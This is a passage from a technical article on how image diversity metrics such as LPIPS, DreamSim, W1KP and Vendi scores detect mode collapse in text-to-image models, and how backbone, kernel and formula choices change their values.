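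Later papers applied the score to tuned models. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) included it among several diversity measures for models tuned on human preferences. *FouRA* (2024) used it to detect mode collapse in models adapted to a new style, and *CuRe* (2025) used it to compare pictures of a single cultural artefact generated from different seeds. The score is no longer the default, and *T-DIG* (2026) instead measures diversity with Vendi scores built on three other similarity measures, including DreamSim.

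### Shifted and mirrored pictures

The two-position example shows that when the contents of an image shift, LPIPS compares each part with whatever now occupies its old position. Deeper layers are less sensitive to small shifts because each of their positions covers a wide area of the image.

Even so, LPIPS reacts to shifts that people can barely see. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed people pairs of images that were identical except for a shift. People answered "the same" 80.7% of the time when the shift was one pixel and 56% of the time when it was two. Ghildyal and Liu then shifted the altered copies in the patch collection by one pixel. With AlexNet, this changed which copy LPIPS rated closer to the original in 6.79% of cases for 64-pixel patches and 2.81% for 256-pixel patches. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance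 of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, estimated that moving a photograph by about 0.05 degrees of visual angle is enough to push LPIPS past the level that corresponds to a noticeable change, whereas people needed a shift of 0.23 degrees to notice one. For rotation, the thresholds were 0.15 degrees for LPIPS and 3.6 degrees for people.

Other results suggest the problem is smaller. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) shifted 64-pixel reference patches by up to five pixels, and LPIPS lost less than one percentage point of agreement with people on which of two copies was closer to the reference. The choice between two copies is usually clear enough that a small shift doesn't change it. LPIPS lost more on the finer question of whether two patches look the same, about 3 points after a two-pixel shift.

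Large shifts matter more for mode collapse. Suppose the dancer fills 2 of 10 positions in front of a plain curtain. If the same dancer moves to an empty part of the stage, 4 positions change, 2 from dancer to curtain and 2 from curtain to dancer. If a different dancer takes the same place and pose, only 2 positions change, and each changes less, since both lists describe a dancer. LPIPS would then rate the images of the same dancer as more varied than the images of different dancers, so it detects repeated compositions more readily than repeated people.

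Mirroring an image should affect anything off-centre much like a large shift, while an image of a dancer in the middle of a symmetrical stage would change mainly at the dancer's limbs. This is an inference from the formula. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested translation, rotation, scale and lighting but not reflection.

Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would remove most of the sensitivity to shifts. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues built such a version in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026). Its rank correlation with people's responses to shifted images was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary design. But in the two-position example both pictures average to (0.5, 0.5), so their distance would be 0. A score built this way could hardly show that a model always puts the dancer in the same place.

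### One figure on changing backgrounds

Now keep the dancer fixed, down to the pose, and change everything behind. Step 6 averages over positions, so the dancer counts only in proportion to the area she fills. If she fills 30% of the frame and the rest differs by 0.8 on average, the distance is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Two wholly unrelated pictures would get 0.8 on the same assumptions. The repetition lowers the score by 30%, and if she filled a tenth of the frame it would lower it by only 10%. (In a real network the dancer also affects neighbouring positions, so the shares are approximate.)

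The average can therefore be high even when the subject never changes, because the formula gives a square of curtain the same weight as a square of the dancer's face.

There are no direct tests of this case, but two results are relevant. *FouRA* notes that images sharing a pose tend to score lower, so repetition does affect the score. The effect may be small, though. *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026) measured LPIPS over 2,000 random pairs of pictures from the same category and 2,000 pairs from different categories, and the averages were 0.666 and 0.719. Pictures from the same category were already 93% as far apart as pictures from different categories, so LPIPS rises only slightly, on average, when the subject changes.

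### Recoloured scenes

If two images have the same shapes but different colours, the distance between them depends on how much the network's channels respond to colour, which the formula alone does not determine. A network that has learned to recognise a car whether it is red or blue may well respond less to the difference in its later layers. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, found that the early layers of VGG capture basic intensity and colour, while later ones summarise shape and structure. The AlexNet version of LPIPS gives zero weight to four fifths of the first layer's channels, but the remaining fifth may include colour-sensitive ones.

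Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess (2026), in *Chroma Clues*, added random noise to either the brightness or the colour of a photograph. Brightness noise raised LPIPS roughly four times as much as colour noise did, with each of three methods of separating brightness from colour. *CHROMA* (2026) also concludes that LPIPS can under-emphasise certain colour changes, but its results varied with the colour space used to add the noise.

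Both experiments used fine-grained noise, whereas a change of palette, such as from red and gold to grey and blue, affects large areas smoothly. The lighting tests by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues (2024) are closer to a change of palette. For changes of equal size in pixel terms, people notice a geometric change more readily than a change in the colour of the light. Only one of the six metrics tested came close to reproducing that order, and it was not LPIPS. So LPIPS responds to a new palette to some degree, but a small rise in the score could come from a large change in palette or a small change in layout. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) make the more general criticism that LPIPS gives a single scale, which does not account for whether colour, composition, content or style matters to the person judging.

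### Texture and noise

Noise alters features at every position, so it can add to the distance across the whole frame. Texture can do the same. Two photographs of the same lawn look alike to a person, but their blades of grass don't line up. Ding and colleagues compared a photograph of grass with a compressed copy and with a second sample of the same grass. People judged the second sample to be the better match, but LPIPS rated the compressed copy as closer. Their metric, DISTS, tolerates such changes because part of it compares channel averages over the whole image. They found that 1,475 such averages are enough to reproduce the look of many textures.

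When a model generates images of dancers from different seeds, details such as wood grain, sequins or a crowd in the dark will vary even if the pictures are otherwise the same. A collapsed model that produces busy backgrounds may therefore get a higher LPIPS diversity score than an equally collapsed one that produces plain backgrounds. LPIPS may also fall when tuning makes backgrounds smoother, even if composition and pose vary as much as before.

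Outright flaws in the images also raise LPIPS. In *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a strong training bonus for differences between outputs raised LPIPS to 0.20, but the pictures became unrealistic, with an FID of 191 (lower is better). Harrington and colleagues adjusted starting noise to make images differ more, and also rewarded the quality of each image so that it would not drop. Researchers need to check image quality before treating a rise in LPIPS as recovered variety.

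### LPIPS inside a Vendi score

The Vendi score needs similarities, and LPIPS gives distances. The obvious conversion, 1 − LPIPS, can fail. To see why, join all the weighted unit-length lists of an image into one long list Φ, after dividing the entries from layer l by √(HₗWₗ). For a 256-pixel picture and AlexNet, Φ has about 640,000 entries. The formula then becomes

LPIPS(x, y) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖².

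LPIPS is a squared Euclidean distance, so its mean over all pairs, like the mean cosine distance, can be high even when the images follow only a few far-apart templates.

Suppose picture 1 has LPIPS 0.2 to both picture 2 and picture 3, which are 0.75 apart. Squared distances allow this, even though the detour through picture 1 adds up to only 0.4. Subtracting from 1 gives

K = [1 0.8 0.8; 0.8 1 0.25; 0.8 0.25 1].

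The eigenvalues of K/3 are about 0.754, 0.25 and −0.004. The Vendi score takes the logarithm of each eigenvalue, and a negative number has no real logarithm, so the score is undefined.

The kernel exp(−γ·LPIPS), with γ any positive number, avoids the problem. For u = Φ(x) and v = Φ(y),

exp(−γ‖u − v‖²) = exp(−γ‖u‖²) · exp(−γ‖v‖²) · exp(2γ u·v).

The last factor expands into the series 1 + 2γ(u·v) + (2γ(u·v))²/2 + …, in which every term is a positive multiple of a power of a dot product. Sums and products of positive semidefinite kernels are positive semidefinite, and the first two factors only rescale rows and columns, so the kernel is valid. It equals 1 when an image is compared with itself.

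The drawback is that γ can be chosen freely. For the three pictures above, the Vendi score is about 1.74 with γ = 1 and 2.73 with γ = 5, because a larger γ makes moderate distances count as complete differences. Scores are comparable only if they use the same γ, and a team that picked γ after seeing the results could make a set look more or less collapsed.

### Backbone and resolution

LPIPS distances also depend on the backbone, the network that supplies the features. AlexNet and VGG have different channels and weights, and nothing in the training puts their distances on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues trained the weights to put two distances in the right order, whatever their size. The two versions match human judgments almost equally often (69.8% for AlexNet and 69.2% for VGG), but an AlexNet distance of 0.4 is not equivalent to a VGG distance of 0.4.

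How much of a picture each LPIPS position covers depends on the picture's resolution. The sizes and steps of AlexNet's filters imply that each position in the last layer covers a square about 163 pixels wide. That square can cover all of a 64-pixel patch, the size used to train the weights. It spans over half the width of a 256-pixel picture and about a sixth of the width of a 1,024-pixel one. Enlarging the same pair of pictures therefore shifts the comparison from large regions to small details.

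Published values therefore make poor benchmarks. *FouRA* gives 0.35 as an example of a low score, while Zhu and colleagues measured 0.262 between unrelated satellite photographs, which tend to be similar in texture and colour. To compare a tuned model with its base model, a team has to resize both sets of images the same way and compute LPIPS with the same backbone and weights.

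## DreamSim and differences that people notice

LPIPS was trained on distorted copies of small patches, but a diversity score has to compare whole pictures that share only a prompt. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected human judgments on such pictures and tuned a distance to match them. The DreamSim distance compares one embedding per image, whereas LPIPS compares images position by position.

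### Triplets from one prompt

Fu and colleagues generated their images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the prompt "An image of a" followed by a category. The categories came from the labels of six public image collections covering objects, flowers, food and scenes. Each triplet consisted of a reference image and two others, A and B, all from the same prompt. The three images could differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or the number of items. A diversity score has almost the same task, since it also compares images that share a prompt.

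Crowd workers chose whether A or B was more similar to the reference. Fu and colleagues wanted choices that people make instinctively and agree on, so they gathered votes in ten rounds and dropped a triplet as soon as a worker disagreed with the earlier votes. They also discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of workers who failed a check question, in which one option was the reference itself. They started with 100,000 triplets and dropped 18,904 at the second vote alone. The 20,019 that remained each had at least six unanimous votes, and about seven on average.

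The collection has few images of people because Fu and colleagues left out categories such as "man" and "baby", for which Stable Diffusion often drew malformed figures. Human faces appear in less than 0.5% of the data. DreamSim was therefore trained on few examples of how people judge a change in a human pose. Its response to a dancer's pose depends mostly on the underlying networks' earlier training and on what DreamSim learned from other subjects.

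### Three networks and a small correction

DreamSim combines three existing networks. DINO learned from images without labels, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP. Each network produces an embedding of the whole image. DreamSim joins each image's three embeddings end to end and takes the cosine distance between the two images' joined embeddings. If each original embedding is a vector of length 1, the cosine similarity of the joined embeddings is the average of the three networks' similarities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.7.

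All three networks receive the picture at 224 by 224 pixels. A face 60 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture shrinks to about 13 pixels, so DreamSim scores are unlikely to reflect whether a distant dancer has the same face in every picture.

The networks have too many weights to retrain safely on 20,019 triplets, so Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction. A weight matrix W becomes W + s·BA, where B has 16 columns, A has 16 rows and s is a fixed scale. If W is 768 × 768, A and B together have 24,576 entries, compared with 589,824 in W. In total, Fu and colleagues trained about 0.67% as many weights as each network has.

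The loss for one triplet is

L = max(0, 0.05 − y·(d(A) − d(B))),

where d(A) and d(B) are the distances of the two pictures from the reference, and y is 1 if people chose B and −1 if they chose A. Suppose people chose B, and d(B) is 0.30. If d(A) is 0.40, the gap is larger than 0.05 and the loss is 0. If d(A) is 0.32, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.03. If d(A) is 0.20, the order is wrong and the loss is 0.15.

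This loss depends only on the difference between two distances from the same reference. It doesn't set how large either distance should be, so a distance of 0.4 need not mean "twice as different" as 0.2. It also never compares the distance between two dancers with the distance between two lighthouses. A mean pairwise distance nevertheless adds all these distances as if they were on a common scale.

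### What 96.2% agreement means

On test triplets held out of training, DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time. The same three networks combined without tuning reached 90.8%, so tuning removed more than half of the errors. LPIPS reached 70.7%, and guessing would give 50%. Five training runs of DreamSim averaged 95.9%, so the result does not depend on a lucky run.

The score depends on the filter. Fu and colleagues discarded about 80% of the original triplets. At least six people judged each test triplet, and all of them gave the same answer. The remaining cases were mostly clear-cut, so a metric could in principle score 100% on them.

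In *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test without the filter. They used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Imagen and DALL-E 3 to make three triplets per model for each of 500 prompts written by users of an image generator. Five workers judged each triplet. DreamSim matched the majority's choice in 75.0% to 77.9% of cases, depending on the model. It matched about 70% of individual votes, but no metric could have matched more than about 80% because the workers disagreed with one another.

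LPIPS matched the majority in 68.6% to 72.0% of cases, about the same as on the filtered triplets, so DreamSim's lead shrank from 25 points to between 5 and 7. The filter may not explain the whole drop, since the prompts and generators also differed and the two teams ran LPIPS on different backbones. Still, the 96.2% was measured on comparisons that people find easy. It is good evidence that DreamSim can detect a severe collapse, but weaker evidence about a small fall in the score, which may come from pairs that people would rank differently.

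Tuning also made the networks more sensitive to appearance and less sensitive to category. Their agreement with human judgments rose on the patch dataset behind LPIPS but fell on THINGS, where people pick the odd one out of three objects. This shift suits measuring within-prompt diversity, because the prompt usually fixes the category.

### Mirrored layouts and new backgrounds

To find out which properties of a picture affect DreamSim's choices, Fu and colleagues altered the triplets and counted how often DreamSim chose the same picture as it had before. They did not compare these choices with people's.

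Mirroring the reference image changed the fewest choices, and removing colour, shading or structure changed more. Fu and colleagues also replaced either the foreground or the background with random noise, which left the outline between them visible. Replacing the foreground changed more choices.

These results suggest that DreamSim can miss two kinds of variation, mirrored layouts and changed backgrounds. Suppose a base model puts the dancer on the left for half the seeds and on the right for the other half, in mirror-image layouts. If a tuned model always puts the dancer on the left, the DreamSim score may hardly fall. Changing backgrounds may also add little to the score. Ten pictures of the same dancer in front of ten different curtains could score low on DreamSim but high on LPIPS, which counts every position equally. DreamSim should therefore be better than LPIPS at detecting a repeated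 subject, but worse at detecting a repeated background.

However, the test recorded only which picture DreamSim judged closer to the reference, not the distances. If mirroring the reference added 0.1 to its distance from both A and B, DreamSim would still make the same choice. So the result doesn't prove that DreamSim places a picture close to its own mirror image. The noise test has a similar limit, because the foreground alone may be enough to determine which picture is closer, even if the backgrounds add a lot to both distances. To check the effect of mirroring, a team could mirror some of its own pictures and measure the distance between each picture and its mirror image.

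### How much colour counts

Fu and colleagues also compared the choices of several metrics with those of simple hand-made measures, such as the overlap between two colour histograms, which record how many pixels have each colour. They did this first on 10,000 random triplets from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and then on their own triplets. The table gives the percentage of triplets in which the histograms and the metric picked the same picture, which would be 50% by chance.

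| Triplets and area compared | LPIPS | DreamSim | DINO | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, whole picture | 65.3 | 58.4 | 55.8 | 54.1 |
| Same prompt, whole picture | 64.3 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Same prompt, foreground | 60.6 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| Same prompt, background | 62.0 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 64.7 |

On COCO, colour explains LPIPS better than it explains DreamSim, and it explains DINO and OpenCLIP least well. Even for LPIPS, colour does only 15 points better than chance.

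The order reverses on triplets from a single prompt, where colour agrees with DreamSim most often and with LPIPS least. Three random photographs may show a kitchen, a giraffe and a beach, which a network can compare by content with little use of colour. Fu and colleagues point out that lower-level features matter more when all three images show the same kind of thing. Images generated from one prompt with different seeds do, so the COCO result probably understates how far the DreamSim score would fall if a model lost its variety of palettes.

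The single-prompt figures may overstate colour's influence. The filter kept a triplet only if one picture was plainly closer to the reference, and such a picture is often closer in several ways at once, so colour could agree with DreamSim's choice without causing it. The ablations are more direct evidence, because removing colour changed some choices. On the same triplets, DreamSim's choices agreed more often with foreground colour (71.7%) than with background colour (65.4%). A new costume colour may therefore raise the score more than a new curtain colour, other things being equal.

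Fu and colleagues also used COCO's labels to measure how similar two pictures were in the area taken up by each kind of countable object, such as people or chairs, and by each background category, such as sky or road. Object similarity matched 58.7% of DreamSim's choices and 53.8% of LPIPS's, while background similarity matched 59.5% and 61.3%. DreamSim is thus more sensitive to objects than LPIPS is, but it also responds to backgrounds. When Fu and colleagues used sketches to search for photographs, DreamSim sometimes returned photographs that simply had a white or grey background.

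### W1KP, a score with a human scale

Since the loss gives DreamSim no meaningful scale, it is hard to tell from a raw distance of 0.3 how similar the pictures look. Tang and colleagues developed W1KP, short for "Words of a Thousand Pictures", to convert DreamSim distances into a score from 0 to 1.

1. Compute the DreamSim embeddings of all images from one prompt, and the Euclidean distance between each pair.
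2. Replace each distance with the share of reference pairs that are no farther apart. The reference sample has 10,000 pairs per generator, made from 1,000 user-written prompts.
3. Average the results over all pairs and subtract the average from 1.

A high W1KP score means that the images are alike. For two images, a score of 0.85 means that 85% of the reference pairs were farther apart. DALL-E 3 scored 0.99 on a prompt for a matte orange ball in the centre of a pure white background. When the prompt asked only for an orange ball against a white background, the score fell to 0.68. The longer prompt leaves little room for the images to differ, so its higher score isn't evidence of mode collapse.

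To describe the scores in words, Tang and colleagues showed workers 1,500 pairs of images, 500 from each generator, and asked how similar the two images were. Three workers rated each pair on a five-point scale. Tang and colleagues merged the top two ratings, took the median for each pair, and looked for the score cutoffs that best reproduced the resulting four levels.

| W1KP score | Level | What pairs at this level typically share |
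|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 1 | High | Details, composition and style |
| 0.4 to 0.85 | Medium | Composition and style |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Low | Style |
| Below 0.2 | None | Very little |

On pairs held out from the fitting, these cutoffs gave the right level 78% of the time, compared with 80% for people and about 40% for always answering "medium", the most common level. The score is therefore almost as reliable as a single human rater at this coarse task.

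However, the cutoffs apply to pairs, and a set's score is an average over pairs. Like any mean pairwise distance, this average can hide the fact that the images follow a few templates. Suppose ten images follow two templates, five images each. If pairs within a template score 0.95 and pairs across templates score 0.10, the average is 0.48, which counts as medium, although no two images in the set have medium similarity.

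Tang and colleagues also define a variant that would expose the templates. It takes every group of k images from the set, finds the most similar pair in each group and averages those similarities. In the example, any three images must include two from the same template, so the variant gives 0.95 when k = 3.

They used this variant to estimate how often a prompt can be reused before it gives near-repeats. For each generator, they made 300 images from each of 50 prompts and looked for the group size at which the closest pair's score passed 0.85 on average. They conclude that a prompt can be reused with 10 to 50 seeds on Imagen and 50 to 200 on SDXL and DALL-E 3. Their plotted averages pass 0.85 sooner, between 5 and 10 images for Imagen and between 50 and 100 for DALL-E 3. In both cases Imagen produced near-repeats much earlier, a difference that four ordinary images from each generator might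 not have revealed.

W1KP's scale is relative to reference pairs from three generators. The score still ranks a newer model's images against those pairs, but nobody has shown that the cutoffs match people's ratings of the newer model's images. Tang and colleagues also deliberately left image quality out of the score.

### Why published figures are seldom comparable

Most papers report DreamSim without calibration, and they compute it in several ways. The most obvious difference is that a high W1KP score means the images are similar, while a high DreamSim distance means they are different.

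The choice of network is easier to overlook. The code that Fu and colleagues released uses all three networks by default, but it also offers single-network versions that run about three times as fast. On the filtered triplets, these are nearly as accurate as the full ensemble, at 95.5% for OpenCLIP, 94.6% for DINO and 93.9% for CLIP. But the loss constrains the order of distances, not their size, so two versions can rank pictures almost identically and still give quite different distances.

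The distance formula varies too. For embeddings of length 1, a pair at cosine distance 0.30 has a squared Euclidean distance of 0.60 and a Euclidean distance of 0.77. Two 2026 papers on reward tuning, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues) and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues), measured Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before tuning it.

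| Source | Networks | Distance | Images per prompt | Score of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passaro and colleagues | OpenCLIP | Cosine | 64 | 0.302 |
| Passaro and colleagues | DINO | Cosine | 64 | 0.405 |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | All three | Squared Euclidean | 40 | 0.647 |

The first two rows describe the same pictures. The third comes from different prompts, but the formula accounts for most of the gap, since halving 0.647 gives 0.324. After Liu, Li and colleagues tuned the model with a standard method that had no safeguard for diversity, its score fell to 0.376. A reader who ignored the formula would conclude that this collapsed model was more diverse than the untuned one in the first row.

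The measured percentage loss of diversity can depend heavily on the network, so no fixed conversion factor can correct for the choice of network. When Passaro and colleagues tuned the model to render legible text, the DINO version of the score fell by 19% on prompts of that kind (from 0.307 to 0.248), while the OpenCLIP version fell by 50% (from 0.258 to 0.128). When they used the same method to tune the model for prompts about the number and arrangement of objects, the two versions fell by similar proportions, 39% and 42%.

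A diversity score's name does not always match its formula. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) describes its score as a variance, but the formula averages squared distances over pairs, which gives twice the variance. The paper's text and formula also differ on whether there were 40 images for each of 25 prompts or 25 images for each of 40 prompts. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also report a "DreamSim variance", from ten images per prompt.

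An average of unsquared Euclidean distances cannot be converted to an average cosine distance without the individual values. For example, two pairs at cosine distances 0.1 and 0.5 have the same average cosine distance as two pairs that are both at 0.3, but the average Euclidean distance is 0.72 for the first two pairs and 0.77 for the second two. Tang and colleagues also found that Euclidean distance agreed with people slightly more often than cosine distance did. The two distances would always make the same choice if the embeddings had length 1, so the embeddings in their test must have varied in length, and the factor of two would not hold for them.

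Some published scores cover a single prompt. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) reports the mean over four images for individual prompts, with values ranging from 0.02 to 0.96. On a prompt about a fairy and an owl, the base model scored 0.81, while three methods that raised the lowest reward in the set scored between 0.02 and 0.08. The highest score, 0.96, came from NegToMe, but its worst image had a reward of −1.44, compared with 0.69 for the base model's worst. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026), which averages the 28 pairs among eight images, advises reading diversity scores together with image quality and how well the images follow the prompt.

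## How the choice of embedding decides what counts as diverse

Passaro and colleagues made two DreamSim measurements of the same text-rendering images. These gave very different estimates of how much tuning had reduced diversity, but both can be correct.

1. A diversity score registers a difference between two images only if that difference changes their embeddings.
2. Training makes a network's embeddings insensitive to some differences.
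3. A rise or fall in the score is therefore direct evidence only about the differences to which the embeddings still respond.

### Testing the premises

The first premise follows from arithmetic, because two images with the same embedding have a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1, whatever they look like. For example, four pictures of the dancer might combine two poses with two palettes before tuning, and keep both poses but only one palette afterwards. With an embedding that records only pose, the Vendi score is 2 before and after. With one that records only palette, it falls from 2 to 1. If the similarity counts both equally, the score falls from 2.83 to 1.75. Real embeddings are less clear-cut, because training can shrink a difference without removing it.

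The second premise needs evidence, because nothing forces a network to discard what its task doesn't require. A network that names objects could still encode the lighting and give it no weight in its last layer. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested what several networks keep. For each class of real photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, they computed a Vendi score from each network's embeddings and another from the raw pixels, then checked whether the same classes came out as diverse. The scores followed pixel diversity closely for MAE and data2vec, two networks trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, but only weakly for Inception, CLIP and DINOv2, the three networks that researchers use most for diversity scores. Those three had evidently lost or shrunk much of the variation in the pixels.

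A diversity score gives no direct evidence about an attribute that its embedding ignores, but it can sometimes give indirect evidence. A model may lose variety in pose and palette at the same time, and a score that responds only to pose would then fall. Someone could infer the loss of colour from that fall only if they knew that the two losses go together. A steady score gives no evidence at all about an attribute that the embedding ignores.

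### What Inception, CLIP and DINOv2 keep

Inception was trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its embedding has 2,048 numbers, each averaged over all positions in the picture, which discards most information about layout. The classes include a stage and a theatre curtain but no dancer, so a diversity score for "a dancer on a stage" based on Inception embeddings may respond more to the scenery than to the pose. Palette matters to the classification task only where colour helps to identify an object. Style probably affects the embedding more than palette does, because ImageNet classifiers rely on texture more than on shape, according to earlier work noted by Stein and colleagues, and a woodcut has a very different texture from a photograph.

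CLIP is trained on images and their captions to raise the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lower the similarity between the image and other captions. The embedding therefore has to encode what captions tend to mention. A caption may well contain "watercolour", "leaping" or "red dress", but it will seldom give the angle of an arm or the dancer's distance from the left edge. CLIP should respond more to style, named colours and broad differences in pose than to composition or fine differences in pose.

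Captions don't account for all the variation among CLIP image embeddings. *Scendi Score* (2024) splits this variation into a part related to the text and a remainder, and uses the remainder to measure the diversity that comes from the model rather than the prompts. When every image has the same prompt, the text can't explain any differences between them, so all within-prompt diversity is in the remainder.

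DINOv2 learned without labels or captions. During training, two copies of the network receive different crops of one image, often with altered colours or added blur, and one copy learns to match the other's output. This rewards an embedding for staying the same when the framing or the colours change. On that basis, the whole-image embedding should respond well to the subject, the setting and the style, and less well to composition and palette. A change of pose is not among the alterations, so the training gives no direct reason to ignore it. (DINOv2 also learns to predict the features of hidden patches, which encourages it to keep more local detail.)

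Stein and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that most affected a comparison between generated and real images. With Inception, the important areas in portraits were typically outside the face, and in bedrooms they covered a single object. With CLIP, they covered a few main objects, such as the eyes and lips or the bed. Stein and colleagues suggest this is because captions leave out texture and finer details. With DINOv2, they usually covered the structure of the whole image as well as the important objects, which is one reason Stein and colleagues recommend it. But a heat map doesn't show which feature of an area the network responds to, so a bright area over the dancer could reflect the pose, the costume or the colour of the costume.

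A separate measure can cover an attribute that an embedding may miss. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) combines DINOv2 similarity with a comparison of colour distributions, calculated separately for the foreground and the background. The paper reports that none of realism, diversity or colour statistics reliably detected collapse alone. It also takes its embeddings from the fifth block of DINOv2 instead of the last, so two scores that both use DINOv2 may rely on different features.

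### Whole images and patches

DINOv2 divides an image into small squares, called patches, and produces one embedding for each. It also produces a single embedding for the whole image, called the class token. Researchers use both kinds of embedding for diversity scores, but the two represent composition very differently.

Harrington and colleagues compute their DINO measure from patch embeddings. They take the mean pairwise cosine distance between the images' embeddings at each patch position, then average over the positions. Like LPIPS, this measure compares only matching positions, so a dancer standing on the left in one image and on the right in another affects the score. The class token isn't tied to a position, so the same difference may hardly affect it.

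In practice, patch distances are much larger than class-token distances. On SDXL-Turbo, Harrington and colleagues measured an average patch distance of 0.588 among four images from one prompt. The Vendi score from the class tokens of such sets averaged 2.00, which four images would get if every pair had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, or a distance of 0.25, less than half the patch distance.

*REPA-G* (2026) gives more direct evidence that pooling features discards layout. The method steers a generator towards the features of a given image, using either the full map of patches or only their average. The experiment used one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with ten new images generated from each using different seeds. Images steered towards the average were much more diverse than those steered towards the full map, as measured by LPIPS, DINOv2 patch distance and a DINOv2 Vendi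 score, and the gap was largest when the steering was strong. The generator could match the average feature while still rearranging the picture, so a score computed from such averages could stay nearly the same if a model lost its variety of arrangements.

### Rankings that change with the embedding

Friedman and Dieng scored the same generated images of bedrooms using Inception embeddings and using pixels, with the images reduced to 32 × 32. Of three generators, StyleGAN had the highest Vendi score with Inception (8.76, against 8.48 for RQ-VT and 7.97 for ADM) and the lowest with pixels (3.09, against 3.67 and 3.27). Among pictures of cats, the main directions of variation in the Inception embeddings corresponded to particular breeds, while those in the pixels corresponded to lightness, darkness and colour. They point out that a set of images with many kinds of object but one palette could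 score high with Inception and low with pixels.

Stein and colleagues compared two versions of DiT-XL-2, an image generator that takes a class as its input. One version used strong guidance, which visibly made the pictures within each class more alike. The table gives Vendi scores for sets of 100 images, each from a single class, averaged over the classes, and for 50,000 images from all classes together.

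| Embedding | One class, unguided | One class, guided | Fall | All classes, unguided | All classes, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 5.50 | 3.25 | 41% | 89.0 | 129.9 |
| CLIP | 10.17 | 5.72 | 44% | 27.6 | 31.9 |
| DINOv2 | 14.17 | 5.61 | 60% | 688.5 | 671.5 |
| SimCLRv2 | 4.99 | 4.15 | 17% | 6.77 | 6.38 |
| MAE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1% | 1.14 | 1.17 |

Over all classes, the guided version scores as more diverse with Inception and CLIP but less diverse with DINOv2. This is probably because guidance makes the classes more distinct from one another while reducing variety within each, and an embedding that mainly separates classes gives more weight to the first effect. Within a single class, which is much closer to a fixed prompt, the guided version scores lower with all five embeddings, but the drop ranges from 1% to 60%.

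Rankings can also change within a single prompt. Harrington and colleagues measured SDXL-Turbo and another fast generator, SANA-Sprint, on 400 prompts from the T2I-CompBench benchmark. SDXL-Turbo was more diverse by DINOv2 patch distance (0.586 against 0.562), but SANA-Sprint was more diverse by DreamSim (0.252 against 0.244). Both gaps are small compared with the variation between prompts, so neither generator was clearly more diverse.

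Large differences in diversity seem more likely than small ones to persist when the embedding changes. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) found that real images scored higher than generated ones on every dataset they tested with DINOv2, and at least as high with DINOv3, CLIP and Inception. Other studies found exceptions. With Inception, Stein and colleagues' guided generator scored 129.9 over all classes, while the real photographs scored 88.6. With pixels as the embedding, two of Friedman and Dieng's three bedroom generators scored higher than the real bedrooms.

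### How a high level of similarity compresses the Vendi score

In the within-class comparison, the same real photographs had an average Vendi score of 15.93 with DINOv2 and only 1.10 with MAE, so the gap comes from the embeddings. If every pair among 100 images had the same similarity, a score of 15.93 would correspond to a similarity of about 0.54, and a score of 1.10 to about 0.99. MAE embeddings are apparently so alike that any two photographs have a cosine similarity close to 1.

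A large shared component lowers the score and also hides collapse. Suppose a base model produces ten unrelated pictures and a tuned model produces two templates, five times each. If unrelated pictures have similarity 0, the Vendi score falls from 10 to 2, a fall of 80%. If another embedding adds a shared component, so that each similarity k becomes 0.9 + 0.1k, unrelated pictures have similarity 0.9 and copies still have similarity 1. The Vendi score then falls from 1.65 for the base model to 1.22 for the tuned model, a fall of only 26%.

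The mean cosine distance doesn't have this problem. It falls by 44% with both embeddings, from 1 to 0.556 with the first and from 0.1 to 0.0556 with the second. A percentage fall in the Vendi score therefore depends on how similar images usually are in the embedding, as well as on what the model has lost. SimCLRv2's fall of 17% and DINOv2's fall of 60% may differ partly for this reason, and not only because the two networks keep different attributes.

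### Kernel bandwidth

A Gaussian kernel lets researchers adjust the level of similarity. For embeddings u and v, it is

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / (2σ²)),

where σ, the bandwidth, sets how far apart two embeddings must be before they count as different. This is the same kind of kernel as exp(−γ·LPIPS), with γ = 1/(2σ²). Only the ratio of distance to bandwidth matters.

Ten images whose embeddings are all 40 apart have a Vendi score of 9.4 with a bandwidth σ of 20, 4.2 with σ = 40 and 2.4 with σ = 60. The score falls because a larger bandwidth makes different images count as similar. A very small bandwidth makes even near-copies count as distinct, so ten images only 10 apart also score 9.4 with σ = 5.

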